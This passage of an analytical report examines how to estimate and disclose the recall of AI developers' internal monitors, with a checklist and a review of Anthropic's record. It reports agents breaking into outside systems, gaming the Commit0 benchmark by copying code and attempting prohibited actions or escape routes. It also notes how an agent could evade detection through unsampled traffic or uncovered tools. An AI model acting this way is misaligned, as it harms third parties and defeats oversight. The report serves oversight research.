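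Results also go out of date. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 publications on testing whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. They stress that evidence from one kind of change does not carry over to every other kind, and that a new model or new conditions of use can make earlier results unrepresentative. A developer would therefore have to repeat its seeded tests whenever it replaced the agents' model, the monitor or the tools.

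### Comparing independent channels

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample have tags, the first sample probably contained about a fifth of all the animals. This is capture-recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. With *n*₁ animals in the first sample, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the simplest estimate of the total is

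*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a monitor finds 40 harmful events and staff independently report 10, including 8 that the monitor also found. The monitor caught 80% of the events staff reported. If it caught 80% of all harmful events, there were 50 in total. The monitor and staff together found 42 different events, so about 8 went undetected.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 staff reports. Catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a recall between about 44% and 97%, so the total could be as high as 90. The developer also needs to record which channel found each event. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that when two inspectors check the same items for defects, the method needs separate counts of the defects found by one, by the other and by both.

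The formula assumes that every event is equally easy to find and that detection by one channel doesn't affect detection by the other. Suppose there are 200 harmful events, 50 obvious and 150 subtle. The monitor finds 80% of the obvious ones (40) and staff find 20% (10), with 8 in common. Neither channel finds any of the subtle ones. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is again 50, although the true total is four times as high.

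The formula can also overestimate the total. If the monitor is good at detecting suspicious code while staff mainly notice odd messages, they will rarely catch the same events. With 2 events in common instead of 8, the formula gives a total of 200, which may be far too high. Nobody can fully check these assumptions, because nobody has seen the events that every channel missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) found that a wrong assumption significantly affected all the estimators it examined, including the ones it proposed.

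OpenAI's statement that its internal monitor flagged everything employees reported compares two channels. With complete overlap, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed cases, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. If staff had reported 10 cases, a monitor with recall *R* would catch all 10 with probability *R*¹⁰, which is 5% when *R* is 0.74. Catching all 10 would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that recall is above about 74%. This lower limit would be 37% with 3 reports and 97% with 100.

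Even this limit applies only to events that staff can notice. A second channel is more informative if it can detect things the monitor can't. For example, Hugging Face's security team stopped an attack that no OpenAI monitor had flagged.

Another possible channel is software that looks for unusual behaviour without a list of known problems. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a method that compares groups of runs and picks out behaviour that is common in one group but not in others. The method revealed a flaw in Commit0, a test of coding ability, that let agents copy the correct code from the project's history. The flaw had inflated the scores of five models. The method would presumably be less likely to find misbehaviour that is equally common in every group.

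### Searching old records again

A developer that gets a better monitor can use it to search stored runs. Each additional event it finds is one that the earlier monitoring missed, so the search puts an upper limit on the earlier monitoring's recall.

Anthropic's 2026 search of its cybersecurity evaluations shows how provisional a count of incidents can be. The search started with about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a model had broken into another organization's systems. But the AI agents Anthropic used to search quickly had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. The first search had therefore found at most three quarters of the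 incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier.

The fourth incident, the January case, had gone undetected for about seven months, compared with about three months for the earliest case known in July.

A search of this kind works only if the developer has kept the records, and it usually finds the kind of problem that prompted it. When a developer claims that its new monitor would have caught a past incident, its engineers already know what the agents did and could have designed the monitor around it. A rule that flagged every message left in a package store would catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face but might never catch anything else. Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A reviewer who knows that a run ended in a break-in may see an obvious warning in a request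 that only looked odd at the time. Both objections apply to OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

A fairer test uses incidents that played no part in building the monitor. The developer finalizes the monitor's instructions and threshold first, then runs it on records of those incidents mixed with ordinary runs from the same period. The ordinary runs are necessary because a newer monitor may catch more incidents simply by flagging more runs. If reviewers take part, they should not know which runs ended badly.

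With several incidents, the developer can tune the monitor on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each incident. It would be better to leave out a whole type of incident at a time, because most of the incidents may be of one type. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected 22 public incidents that could be used for this test if developers shared the underlying records. In 19 of them, the agent had an open route out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. If these incidents were left out one at a time, a monitor that flagged every unexpected outside connection might do well in almost every round and still miss an agent that sabotaged code inside the company.

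### What a usable record states

A reader could make reasonable use of a detection record that included the following.

| Item | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of activity that sensors record and monitors read, for each kind of work |
| Denominator | How many runs, actions or accounts the monitor examined |
| Threshold | What score or severity triggers an alert, and when this changed |
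| Alerts by outcome | How many were real, false, deliberate tests or unresolved |
| Recall estimate | The figure, its margin of error, the method and the kinds of event tested |
| Delay | The time from event to detection and from detection to response |
| Outages | When any sensor or monitor was not working, and what it would have covered |
| Changes of model | When the developer replaced the agents' model or the monitor's |
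| Who checked | Who reviewed the record, what they could see and what they could not |

A detection record should report coverage separately for each kind of work, because high coverage in one area can hide a gap in another. OpenAI's monitor covered nearly all internal coding but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

A detection record should separate real alerts into blocked attempts and completed actions. In one study that Bouke cites, agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. A developer that counted only completed actions could halve its total by tightening permissions, even if its agents attempted prohibited actions just as often. The total would also leave out agents' attempts to stop. According to Bouke, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's January incident tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration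 prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times.

Anyone reporting a recall estimate should state what the monitor could read. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could read the agent's reasoning. The report should also include a margin of error for the estimate. A participant in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that recording the uncertainty of monitoring results was extremely important but that people ignored it. Another complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

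Outages matter because a period without monitoring can look like a period without incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) traces this to a setting meant for internal testing. Switching off the blocking also switched off the labels that would have marked conversations for review. A record for those eleven months would have contained no alerts from the platforms, whatever people had asked. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the platforms.

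Current publications omit much of what is on this list. Bouke checked incident reports and published tests of agents against a somewhat different list, designed for estimating how often agents overstep their limits. Of 102 tests, 79 did not distinguish an agent that ran out of its allowed attempts from one that failed, and only 11 fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. None recorded everything he needed for his calculation. The incident reports did not include how many attempts failed before one succeeded. Bouke also points out that when a monitor only observes, any estimate based on its records will be too low if agents conceal their actions.

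### Whether developers should publish these figures

Publication could help an agent, or a person misusing one, avoid detection. For example, an agent that learned which traffic is rarely sampled could choose to work there. Anthropic withheld details of its monitoring's weaknesses from its August 2026 risk report for a similar reason. ai.rud.is calls this reasonable, but still "a notable extra gap in transparency".

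Developers have other reasons not to disclose their monitoring failures. Charnock and colleagues describe how a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear being forced to hand over a frank account of its monitoring. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a careful company that publishes its failures takes on legal and reputational risks that a secretive one avoids.

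However, outsiders cannot judge a developer's safety claims without figures, and one company's disclosure can lead another to look for the same problem. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the office of Representative Greg Casar of Texas, Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That review found the three break-ins, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to review their transcripts. This is good evidence for publishing incidents promptly, but weaker evidence for publishing routine statistics.

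The risk of publishing a detection figure depends on which figure it is. An agent that learns overall recall is 60% knows that it has a fair chance of escaping notice, but not how to improve that chance. If it learns which tools no sensor covers, it knows exactly what to use. The nuclear-test network is still useful even though its detection limits are public, but a country that wants to exploit those limits may have to dig an enormous cavity. An agent might only have to choose a different tool, so the comparison supports publishing overall figures more than specific gaps in coverage.

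Developers can publish many gaps once they have closed them. After METR found the fault that left subagents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, and METR later described it publicly. Weaknesses that take months to fix are harder to disclose, but one option is to show them to an independent reviewer who can tell the public whether they matter. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version of its first sabotage risk report and published that version with a review by METR. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also received nonpublic evidence.

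This works only if the developer cannot use secrecy to suppress bad news. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep control of the text. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. Existing practice is looser; METR's report on four companies, for instance, omits some supporting information without marking each omission. After Anthropic declined to provide information that the members of Congress had requested, they asked it to publish a complete timeline of its three incidents and METR's full findings.

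Laws can also require disclosure. California already requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, normally every three months. An Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of compliance with its safety rules. Developers could give an authority or auditor the figures that are too sensitive to publish, and if every large developer had to report, none would gain an advantage by withholding its figures.

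On balance, it seems better to publish totals, recall, delays and past outages than to withhold them. This does not extend to unfixed gaps or the exact wording of a monitor's instructions, because publishing those could help an evader a lot while adding little to what the public knows.

### Anthropic's record against the list

Anthropic has published more about its internal monitoring than most developers have. The table draws mainly on the company's August 2026 risk report, along with its other disclosures and outside reviews.

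| Item | What is public | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sampling rates for five kinds of traffic, and an admission that some agent use is not covered | Good |
| Denominator | Totals for searches of old records, such as 133 million exchanges | Good for the searches, weaker for routine monitoring |
| Threshold | Which monitor reads which traffic, and that a second stage removes false alarms | Partial |
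| Alerts by outcome | A breakdown of the 1,197 transcripts flagged in the biological search, and about 50 runs a week sent for manual review in routine monitoring | Good for the search, weaker for routine monitoring |
| Recall estimate | Catch rates above 80% in Anthropic's own tests | Partial |
| Delay | Dates of particular incidents | Partial |
| Outages | The eleven months without biological filters | Good, though late |
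| Changes of model | The models used as monitors, and an admission that filters sometimes change without a new test of recall | Partial |
| Who checked | A three-week test by one METR employee, covering part of the system | Partial |

The recall estimate is the weakest point. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, in which a model summarises flagged runs and people review them. If the monitor caught 80% of attacks and the later stages correctly forwarded 70% of those, the overall catch rate would be 56%. The METR test also predates the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

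The August report's coverage figures also went out of date quickly. The report covers events up to 15 July, and by the end of August Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents.

Anthropic could answer the most important open question by testing the whole monitoring chain with planted events. An outside evaluator would choose several kinds of event and keep the list, and Anthropic would plant them in each kind of traffic, including the traffic it rarely samples. Anthropic could then publish one recall figure for each kind of event, with its margin of error and the typical delay before detection. These figures would give little help to an agent trying to avoid detection.
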